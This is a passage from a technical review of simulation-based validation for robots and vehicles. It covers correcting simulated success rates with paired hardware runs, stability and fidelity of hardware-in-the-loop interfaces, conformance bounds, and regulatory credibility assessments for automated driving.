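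Using the absolute difference makes the bound looser than necessary. A robot that does better than its simulator increases g, and so does random variation, even if the simulator is perfect. The average drop from simulation to hardware would avoid both problems and give a valid bound by the same argument. It is also unclear how much hardware time the method saves. Akella and colleagues use the simulator because searching for the lowest margin directly on the robot might take too many runs, but every step of the search for g also needs a robot run. The method saves time only if the gap varies more smoothly with the command than the margin does.

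Finally, the bound concerns an expected margin, so even a positive bound would allow some runs to fail.

### Correcting many simulations with a few hardware runs

If an average is all that engineers want, they can get it more cheaply. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for correcting many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots. In its simplest form, the estimate of the hardware's success rate is

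(average result of the simulations) + (average of hardware result minus simulated result, over the paired runs).

A simulator that is too optimistic raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount on average, so its bias cancels. The bias cancels only if the paired runs and the additional simulations sample the same range of conditions.

Suppose a cart succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulations, and in 50 paired runs the hardware does 6 percentage points worse than the simulator. The estimate is 92 − 6 = 86%. Its variance is

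Var(hardware − simulation)/50 + Var(simulation)/10,000.

The second term is negligible, so the precision depends on how often the simulator and the hardware disagree about the same run. In this table, the hardware always succeeds in 43 of its 50 runs and the simulator in 46 of the corresponding ones:

| Evidence | Only simulation succeeds | Only hardware succeeds | Correlation | Estimate with approximate 95% interval |
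|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hardware runs alone | – | – | – | 86% ± 9.6 points |
| Well-correlated simulator added | 3 pairs | 0 pairs | 0.73 | 86% ± 6.6 points |
| Poorly correlated simulator added | 6 pairs | 3 pairs | 0.09 | 86% ± 11.7 points |

With the well-correlated simulator, 50 hardware runs give as good an estimate as about 106 would without simulation. The poorly correlated simulator has exactly the same success rate, but using it makes the estimate worse than using the hardware runs alone. Badithela and colleagues state that simulations help only if the differences between simulation and hardware results vary less than the hardware results do.

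These intervals assume a normally distributed error, which is doubtful with only three disagreements. A cautious calculation with exact binomial limits puts the lower end at about 74% with the good simulator and 73% without it. With so few runs, most of the apparent gain from the simulator comes from the normal approximation.

Engineers can also give the simulator less weight by multiplying its results by a factor β in both terms. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with n pairs, k additional simulations and the best β, the variance is

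(1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(hardware)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between hardware and simulated results over the pairs. With unlimited simulations, the share of hardware runs saved is ρ². A correlation of 0.7 saves about half of them and a correlation of 0.3 only 9%.

In theory, this can never be worse than using the hardware alone, but engineers have to estimate β from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed results, the weighted estimate then beats the plain hardware average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.14 for n = 50 pairs. Using the same pairs to choose β and to compute the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow.

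### What correlation real robots achieve

Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and puts them in a box or on a plate. Luo and colleagues compared recorded drives with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes. They also compared a walking robot's speed errors with those in simulation.

| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | Worth 807 hardware runs |
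| Arm, controller trained on one object | 60 | 0.70 | Over 25% of hardware trials saved |
| Arm, general-purpose controller | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% saved |
| The same controller, easier starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Walking robot's speed error | 200 | 0.07 | None |

The driving result is impressive, but much of the correlation presumably comes from the scenes, because a truck that passes close by in the recording also does so in the reconstruction.

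Using the simulator roughly halved the variance for the arm's one-object controller, which in a large sample would reduce the number of trials needed by almost half. The actual reduction was a little over a quarter because Badithela and colleagues used intervals that are valid for small samples. The general-purpose controller scored 98% on hardware with the easier starting positions, so there was hardly any variation for a simulator to predict.

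The arm experiments may be biased because the additional simulations used objects from a digital library instead of scans of more real objects. In the general-purpose test with moderate correlation, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library's. The difference may be due to chance. But if the library's objects are harder, the estimate is about 5 points too low, and the correction can't remove this error because it uses only the paired objects.

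For the walking robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small correction on 50 of the pairs, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculate that 145 pairs could then replace 200 hardware runs, but the 50 training pairs bring the total to 195, which removes almost all of the saving. The variance they report fell by only 6%.

Randomness in the robot limits the correlation between simulated and hardware results, even if the simulator is perfect. If a grasp from the same position succeeds or fails by chance, one simulated attempt is a poor predictor of the result on hardware. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging many simulated attempts from slightly different positions.

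Robotics papers often report another correlation, between the success rates of several controllers in simulation and in reality. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes it the main measure of a learned simulator's quality. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a simulator that generates video reaches a rank correlation of 0.94 over 24 combinations of task, controller and difficulty, with an average error of 7 points in the success rate, though it is compared with another simulator rather than with hardware. This correlation is the right measure for choosing the best of several controllers, but engineers can't use it to work out how many hardware runs they can save when testing one of them. A simulator could match the hardware success rate of every controller and still fail on different runs, and then the paired correction wouldn't reduce the number of hardware runs needed.

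The run-by-run correlation is hard to measure. If 50 pairs of normally distributed results give a correlation of 0.5, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.68, so the saving could be between 7% and 47%. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that telling two such correlations apart takes several hundred pairs.

### Estimates without pairs

Pairing requires engineers to reproduce each hardware run in simulation, which isn't always possible. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network on data from simulations, older controllers and other robots to predict the hardware result from the conditions of a run. The network replaces the simulator in the formula, and separate hardware runs correct the network's bias. This reduced the variance by up to 38%.

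Chen and Weng compute a confidence interval for the hardware's success rate from hardware runs, and use simulators only to choose bets. For each candidate success rate μ, they start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after every run by 1 + b(y − μ), where y is the result and b is a bet chosen before the run. If μ is the true rate, the game is fair, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval consists of every μ whose stake has not reached 20. It remains valid even if engineers check it after each run and stop whenever they like. A bad simulator leads to bad bets, which make the interval wider but not invalid.

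The intervals were about half as wide as those of the comparison methods, but only 10% narrower with ten or fewer runs. Two of the three robot tests had no simulator of the robot and used invented probability distributions to set the bets. So a good part of the improvement must come from the betting method rather than from knowledge of the robot.

### A rate in place of a proof

Unlike a closed-loop proof, an estimate of 86% guarantees nothing about any particular starting state or disturbance. All the failures might come from one corner of the room, and a user who always starts there would see only failures. Luo and colleagues acknowledge in *Sim2Val* that their method concerns average performance and may miss rare, severe cases.

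The correction is also least useful when engineers have proved that the model never hits the wall, because every accurate simulation then succeeds. Since the simulated results don't vary, they can't correlate with the hardware results, and the estimate reduces to the hardware's own success rate. Engineers can still use simulated margins to estimate the hardware's average margin, but a good average doesn't rule out collisions. If all 50 hardware runs succeed, the collision rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, and running more successful simulations would not lower that figure.

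## Validation with hardware in the loop

Engineers often need evidence before they have a complete machine to test. They can connect the parts they already have to a simulation of the rest. *Interfacing Issues in Real-Time Digital Simulators* (Ren, Sloderbeck et al., 2011) divides such a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test into the hardware under test, the simulated system and the interface that links them. The simulation has to run in real time to keep pace with the hardware.

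### What is real at each stage

Engineers usually replace simulated parts with real ones in stages:

| Stage | Real | Simulated | Differences it can expose | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing | Control law, plant, surroundings | Faults in the control design, if the plant model is right | Everything physical |
| Software in the loop | Control program | Computer, plant, surroundings | Programming errors, rounding | Timing on the real processor, plant |
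| Processor in the loop | Program and processor | Sensors, actuators, plant, surroundings | Computing time, memory use | Wiring, sensors, actuators, plant |
| Hardware in the loop | Control unit, sometimes sensors and actuators | Rest of the plant, surroundings | Faulty connections, signal delays, faults in the real components | Whatever is still simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Whole moving vehicle | Traffic, often the sensor readings | Errors in the model of steering, braking and motion | Real sensing, real road users |

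Labels such as "hardware in the loop" are used loosely. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) surveyed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and warn that these labels don't settle which components are real. They therefore classify six components of each test separately, from the road to the vehicle's control unit.

For a car, "hardware in the loop" may mean a single control unit. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), the term also covers real sensors, actuators and the board that controls the spacecraft's orientation. But the tests did not measure the force that the actuators produced. If the simulator computes the spacecraft's motion from the commands alone, an actuator that delivers half the force it should could still pass the tests.

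Testing a controller against a simulated plant gives no evidence about whether the plant model is accurate. Suppose engineers connect the cart's real control computer to a simulation of ẋ = −x + u. The result is the same whether the real cart has the drag in the model, 10% more drag or a motor wired backwards, because the real cart isn't part of the test. The proof also assumes that the computer carries out the verified control law, and the test can show that it does.

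Timing is part of that assumption. The plant ẏ = −y + 100u with unit feedback is stable if the controller responds instantly, but by a standard frequency calculation, the loop becomes unstable once the command arrives more than about 16 ms late. A processor that needs 20 ms to compute the command would fail a processor-in-the-loop test, although the same program could pass a software test that treats computation as instantaneous.

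A hardware-in-the-loop test can expose the lagged plant's instability only if the bench reproduces the lags. If the lags come from the motor and amplifier, the loop becomes unstable when the real motor and amplifier are on the bench, but settles as it does in the model when the bench simulates both with the simple plant's equation.

Computing load is easier to reproduce on a test bench than physics. *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean* (2025) reports that the vehicle's computer used 26.5% of its processing capacity and 8.21% of its memory on the bench, compared with 27.4% and 8.29% on real missions. This is good evidence that the bench loads the computer realistically, but it doesn't show that the simulated vehicle moves through water like the real one.

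Some timing faults appear even without a closed loop. Ren and colleagues describe engineers who developed a controller for a vehicle's electric motor by playing simulated waveforms into it. Some mathematical functions took so long to compute that they disrupted the position-sensor signal and the pulses that switch the motor current. The engineers rewrote the functions before connecting the controller to expensive equipment. Since the waveforms don't react to the controller's commands, this kind of test can't show whether the loop is stable.

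### Errors that the test rig adds

A simulator that advances in fixed steps can respond to a command only at the end of a step. If a power converter switches every 100 µs and the simulator's step is 10 µs, a switching event can take effect almost a tenth of a cycle late. Ren and colleagues describe two remedies. The simulator can record when the event happened and interpolate, or it can run on programmable chips with steps shorter than a microsecond.

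The rig also has to turn simulated quantities into physical ones that real sensors can measure. Koehler, Mayer and Herkersdorf, in *Determining the Fidelity of Hardware-In-the-Loop Simulation Coupling Systems*, give the example of a real temperature sensor in an air duct. A heating element 0.1 m upstream of the sensor reproduces the simulated temperature. With air moving at 1 m/s, each change reaches the sensor 0.1 s late, plus the time the element takes to warm up. A controller that overshoots on this rig might work well in the real machine.

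Tests on a rig can also be easier than real operation. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) notes that simulations often leave out timing drift and miscalibration in sensors, and idealize the delays, limits and wear of actuators. A drone can then pass with cleaner measurements and more responsive motors than it will have in flight.

### A stable circuit that becomes unstable on the bench

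Power HIL tests exchange substantial electrical power between the real and simulated parts, so they need an amplifier between the two. *Improve the Stability and the Accuracy of Power Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Ren, Steurer and Baldwin, 2008) analyses the stability of these tests using the transfer function of the loop that the interface creates. This loop can become unstable even when the circuit under test consists of only two resistors.

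Suppose a voltage source V₀ has an internal resistance Zₛ and feeds a load with resistance Z_h. In the real circuit, the voltage across the load is

v = V₀ · Z_h / (Zₛ + Z_h),

which is stable for any positive resistances. Now simulate the source and its resistance, and keep the load real. The simplest interface works as follows:

1. The simulator computes a voltage v, and the amplifier applies it to the load.
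2. The load draws the current i = v/Z_h.
3. The rig measures this current and returns it to the simulator.
4. The simulator subtracts the voltage lost in the source's resistance, which gives the next voltage, V₀ − Zₛi.

If one round takes a time T, then

v(t) = V₀ − (Zₛ/Z_h) · v(t − T).

Subtracting the correct voltage from both sides shows that each round multiplies the error by −Zₛ/Z_h, so the error shrinks only if Zₛ/Z_h is below 1.

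For a 3 V source, a simulated resistance of 2 Ω and a real load of 1 Ω, the correct voltage is 1 V. Starting from zero, the rig produces 3, −3, 9 and −15 V, and the error doubles at each step until part of the rig reaches its limit. With the resistances swapped, the correct voltage is 2 V, and the rig produces 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875 V, converging to the correct value.

A faster interface only makes the error double sooner. The amplifier also has to limit high frequencies, or the engineers have to change the interface. If the simulator sends a current to the load and receives the voltage back, each round multiplies the error by −Z_h/Zₛ instead. The 2 Ω source and 1 Ω load then work, but a 1 Ω source with a 2 Ω load fails.

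*Operational Range of Several Interface Algorithms for Different Power Hardware-In-The-Loop Setups* (2017) gives the general form of the loop's transfer function for the simplest interface,

F(s) = e^(−sT) · A(s) · M(s) · Zₛ(s)/Z_h(s),

where A describes the amplifier and M the measuring probe. By the small-gain argument, the loop is stable if its parts are stable and |F| stays below 1 at every frequency. A filter that removes everything above about 1,000 Hz from the returned current raised the calculated limit on the ratio from 1 to 3.13. In a laboratory test with a filter and a real load of 53 Ω, the rig was stable only for ratios below 1.5.

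The filter may remove fast behaviour that the real circuit would have. Another interface, the damping impedance method, adds a simulated copy of the load's impedance, and its loop gain falls to zero if the copy is exact. It stayed stable throughout the laboratory test but needed an extra coupling resistance of 104.9 Ω, about twice the load. According to the paper, this resistance strongly affected the measured values. Making an exact copy also requires knowing the hardware's impedance in advance.

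The simplest interface can be inaccurate even when it is stable. The paper reports total delays of 30 µs with one amplifier and 90 µs with another. For a ratio of 0.5 and a delay of 90 µs, the equation above gives a voltage error of about 1% at 50 Hz but 19% at 1,000 Hz. The rig could therefore be accurate enough to test how a device responds to ordinary mains voltage but not how it responds to fast disturbances.

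### Measuring the accuracy of the bench

Marko Bacic proposed judging an interface by its transparency. According to Ren and colleagues' 2011 review, this means comparing the impedance presented to each side through the interface with the impedance that would be presented to it in the real system. In *Two-port network modelling for hardware-in-the-loop simulators* (2007), Bacic models the rig as a two-port network, a component with one pair of connections for the hardware and another for the simulation.

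Ren and colleagues object that transparency describes only the interface and ignores the loop. The resistor example supports them. An interface that reproduces every signal exactly but a microsecond late is almost perfectly transparent, yet with 2 Ω against 1 Ω the error still doubles every round. The same difficulty arose with the simple and lagged plants, whose open-loop responses were almost indistinguishable.

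Koehler and colleagues turn transparency into a score. They write the interface's transfer function as a ratio of two polynomials, take a weighted distance D between their coefficients and define

fidelity = 1/(1 + D).

An interface that changes nothing scores 1. The rig for the temperature sensor scores 0.847 with air moving at 1 m/s and 0.982 at 10 m/s. Replacing the steel heating element with a copper one raises the score at 1 m/s only to 0.848, so the delay in the duct matters much more than the heater.

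The ranking is sensible, but the scores depend on the unit of time. If the calculation used milliseconds instead of seconds, the coefficient of s would be 1,000 times larger, that of s² would be a million times larger, and the score of 0.847 would fall below 0.0001. Engineers also cannot convert these scores into metres or volts to subtract them from a margin.

*A Data-driven approach to Determining the Fidelity in the Hardware-in-the-loop Systems* (Nandanoori, Arthur-Durett and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar distance but estimates the transfer function from recordings of the signals entering and leaving the interface, so the method doesn't require a model of the interface. The paper distinguishes the fidelity of the interface from the fidelity of the whole HIL setup to the real system, and measures only the fidelity of the interface.

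The method by MacDiarmid and Bacic, also described in the 2011 review, is more useful for conformance. It bounds the difference over time between the HIL test and the real system. The simulated part and the interface have to be linear. The hardware may be nonlinear, but its output has to be smooth and stay within a known ellipsoid. The method combines this ellipsoid with the possible states of the simulation into another ellipsoid that contains the error. If the hardware is strongly nonlinear, the ellipsoids may have to be so large that the bound becomes useless.

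An error bound of this kind can enter the conformance argument directly. Imagine an ideal bench, with the same real parts and the same simulation but a perfect interface. For any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality,

d(model, machine) ≤ d(model, bench) + d(bench, ideal bench) + d(ideal bench, machine).

Engineers can measure the distance between the model and the bench in paired runs, and a method like MacDiarmid and Bacic's may bound the interface error. The remaining distance comes from everything the bench simulates, and bench tests cannot measure it.

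In the cart example, suppose the bench stays within 0.10 m of the model and the interface adds at most another 0.05 m of error. That leaves 0.25 m of the model's 0.40 m clearance for errors in the simulated part. If the bench simulates the cart with the same equation as the proof, this 0.25 m must cover the entire difference in drag, and the engineers have to drive the real cart to find out whether it does.

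All three distances have to describe complete closed-loop runs. At 2 m/s, a delay of 5 ms displaces a recording by only 0.01 m, but the same delay inside a feedback loop can have a much larger effect. If the three bounds are statistical, their failure probabilities also add up. A small distance between model and bench doesn't prove that the interface is accurate, because the interface's error may cancel an error in the hardware.

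### The same drives in simulation, in the loop and on the floor

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matching tests with a small model car and a simulation of it. The car had to stay in its lane on an indoor track and avoid obstacles. They compared four setups:

- simulation only;
- vehicle in the loop, where the real car moves but receives simulated sensor readings;
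- mixed reality, where the real car uses its own sensors and the rig inserts virtual objects into their readings;
- the real car with real obstacles.

They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turns camera images directly into commands, trained on images from the real track. The other was a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path and then follows it. On an easy course, both succeeded in every run on all four setups. The other courses produced these failures:

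| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

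On the bend, the simulation showed a problem with the neural network that did not occur in reality and missed a real problem with the modular system. Putting the real car in the loop did not correct the error for the neural network, which still received simulated images.

To find out why the modular system failed, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then succeeded in all eight runs, in simulation and on the real car, and the average distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. So the sensing caused the failures, and the simulated depth sensor was too good to reproduce them. The verified racing car's sensor model had the same kind of fault, because it left out LiDAR reflections.

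Another experiment compared how the real and simulated cars responded to identical commands. In left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 m smaller than the real car's radius of 1.79 m. With the vehicle in the loop, the error was zero, as expected, because that setup copies the real car's tracked position into the simulator. The straight-line results are inconsistent. The simulated car reportedly travelled 0.87 m further than the real one in the same three seconds, but at an average speed 0.43 m/s lower.

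The number of runs limits what we can conclude about failure rates. If the neural network were equally likely to fail on the bend in both setups, the chance of a split of five failures against none would be less than 1%. Under the same assumption, the modular system would have about an 8% chance of a split at least as uneven as four failures in eight runs against none. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, so the matching counts in mixed reality don't show that the failure rates match.

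Matching outcomes also don't guarantee similar paths. The mixed-reality and real setups both had four failures, but the modular system's mixed-reality paths on the bend were on average 0.84 m from the real ones, on a track about 4 m across. This distance accounts for the order of the points but not their timing. A proof with a margin of 0.40 m would not carry over to the real system.

All four setups ran the driving software on the same workstation, so the study did not test the effects of an on-board computer that is too slow. The car was small and the simulator's images were not fully realistic, which may have made the differences larger than they would be with industrial tools. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size vehicles, though of a different magnitude.

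Few studies trace an error from a sensor to a crash. In the 2026 survey, only 61 of the 235 studies report measurements from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even these studies don't necessarily establish which discrepancy changed a test's result.

### Conformance tests in automotive development

According to Rausch and Oehlerking, engineers in ordinary automotive development use models to close the loop in tests, but the safety argument relies much more on data from the physical system than on the models. A poor model then wastes testing effort or hides faults that later tests may still find. If the safety argument instead relies on a proof about the model, a poor model undermines that argument, so the model has to be tested.

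Their report for UnCoVerCPS, a European research project on verifying such systems, fits this into processes car makers already have. The enlarged model becomes a specification, and a recording from the car passes if the model could have produced it. Engineers can then reuse their methods for testing against specifications. They can also run the check while the car is driving, much as existing diagnostic software compares measured values with predicted ones to detect a broken component. For the vehicle models in the report, the check is whether measured values lie within intervals.

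The recordings used for the enlarged models came from a Volkswagen Passat. It drove four manoeuvres, ranging from a single lane change to a slalom, five times each at 10 m/s, with a sideways acceleration of at most 2 m/s². The runs covered about 3 km in total. The controller was active throughout, so the recordings show closed-loop behaviour, but conformance to them provides no evidence about emergency manoeuvres at motorway speed.

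Rausch and Oehlerking choose further tests by measuring how far inside the model's reachable set each recorded point lies. The value is 1 at the centre, 0 on the boundary and negative outside, and a test's result is the lowest value during the run. Bayesian optimization then picks new tests for which its statistical model predicts a low result or is very uncertain. The same statistical model can also estimate the probability that another randomly chosen test would fail, which helps in deciding when to stop.

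This estimate depends heavily on how quickly the engineers assume results can change between neighbouring tests. Rausch and Oehlerking acknowledge that, for the same tests, different assumptions can produce any probability between 0 and 1. They argue that the assumptions should come from physics, and that deciding how much testing is enough is a matter for society and official standards.

### Simulation as evidence for regulators

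Official rules generally ask for a credibility assessment, a documented argument that a simulation is good enough for its purpose. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, set out such an assessment when the EU adopted it in 2022. It has five headings:

- capability: what the simulation can do and what risks come with using it;
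- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data;
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are;
- usability: what training its users need and how well the manufacturer manages its use;
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the vehicle's intended operating conditions.

The manufacturer has to compare simulated and real results. The regulation doesn't prescribe one distance measure or one permitted error for every simulation, so the manufacturer also has to justify the ones it chooses.

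UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, for approving vehicles, and a companion Global Technical Regulation.

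The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). According to UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the companion regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing. They also need a safety management system, a documented safety case and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. A separate UNECE guidance document covers the credibility of simulations, among many other subjects.

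NASA published its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008 and revision B in 2024. The original version grades a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, input data quality and the uncertainty of the results. The top validation grade requires the results to agree with real-world data. A decision-maker can use the grades to judge how strong the evidence is, but even a validation grade of 4 does not give the size of the simulation's error in physical units such as metres.

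None of these assessments can replace a conformance bound. Suppose a simulated cart always stops exactly 0.5 m short of where the real one does. Their stopping positions are perfectly correlated, so a manufacturer that measured accuracy by correlation could report an excellent result. But if the simulated cart stops 0.40 m from the wall, the real cart hits it. A bound on the largest position error would have shown that the proof of the model's safety doesn't carry over to the real cart.

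A conformance bound covers much less than a credibility assessment. A bound of 0.25 m with 95% coverage would be good evidence under the EU's accuracy heading. It wouldn't show that the engineers used the simulator version they had validated, or that anyone had checked the simulator's code. The bound also depends on the assumption that the test runs represent the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, which the manufacturer has to argue for under the fitness-for-purpose heading.
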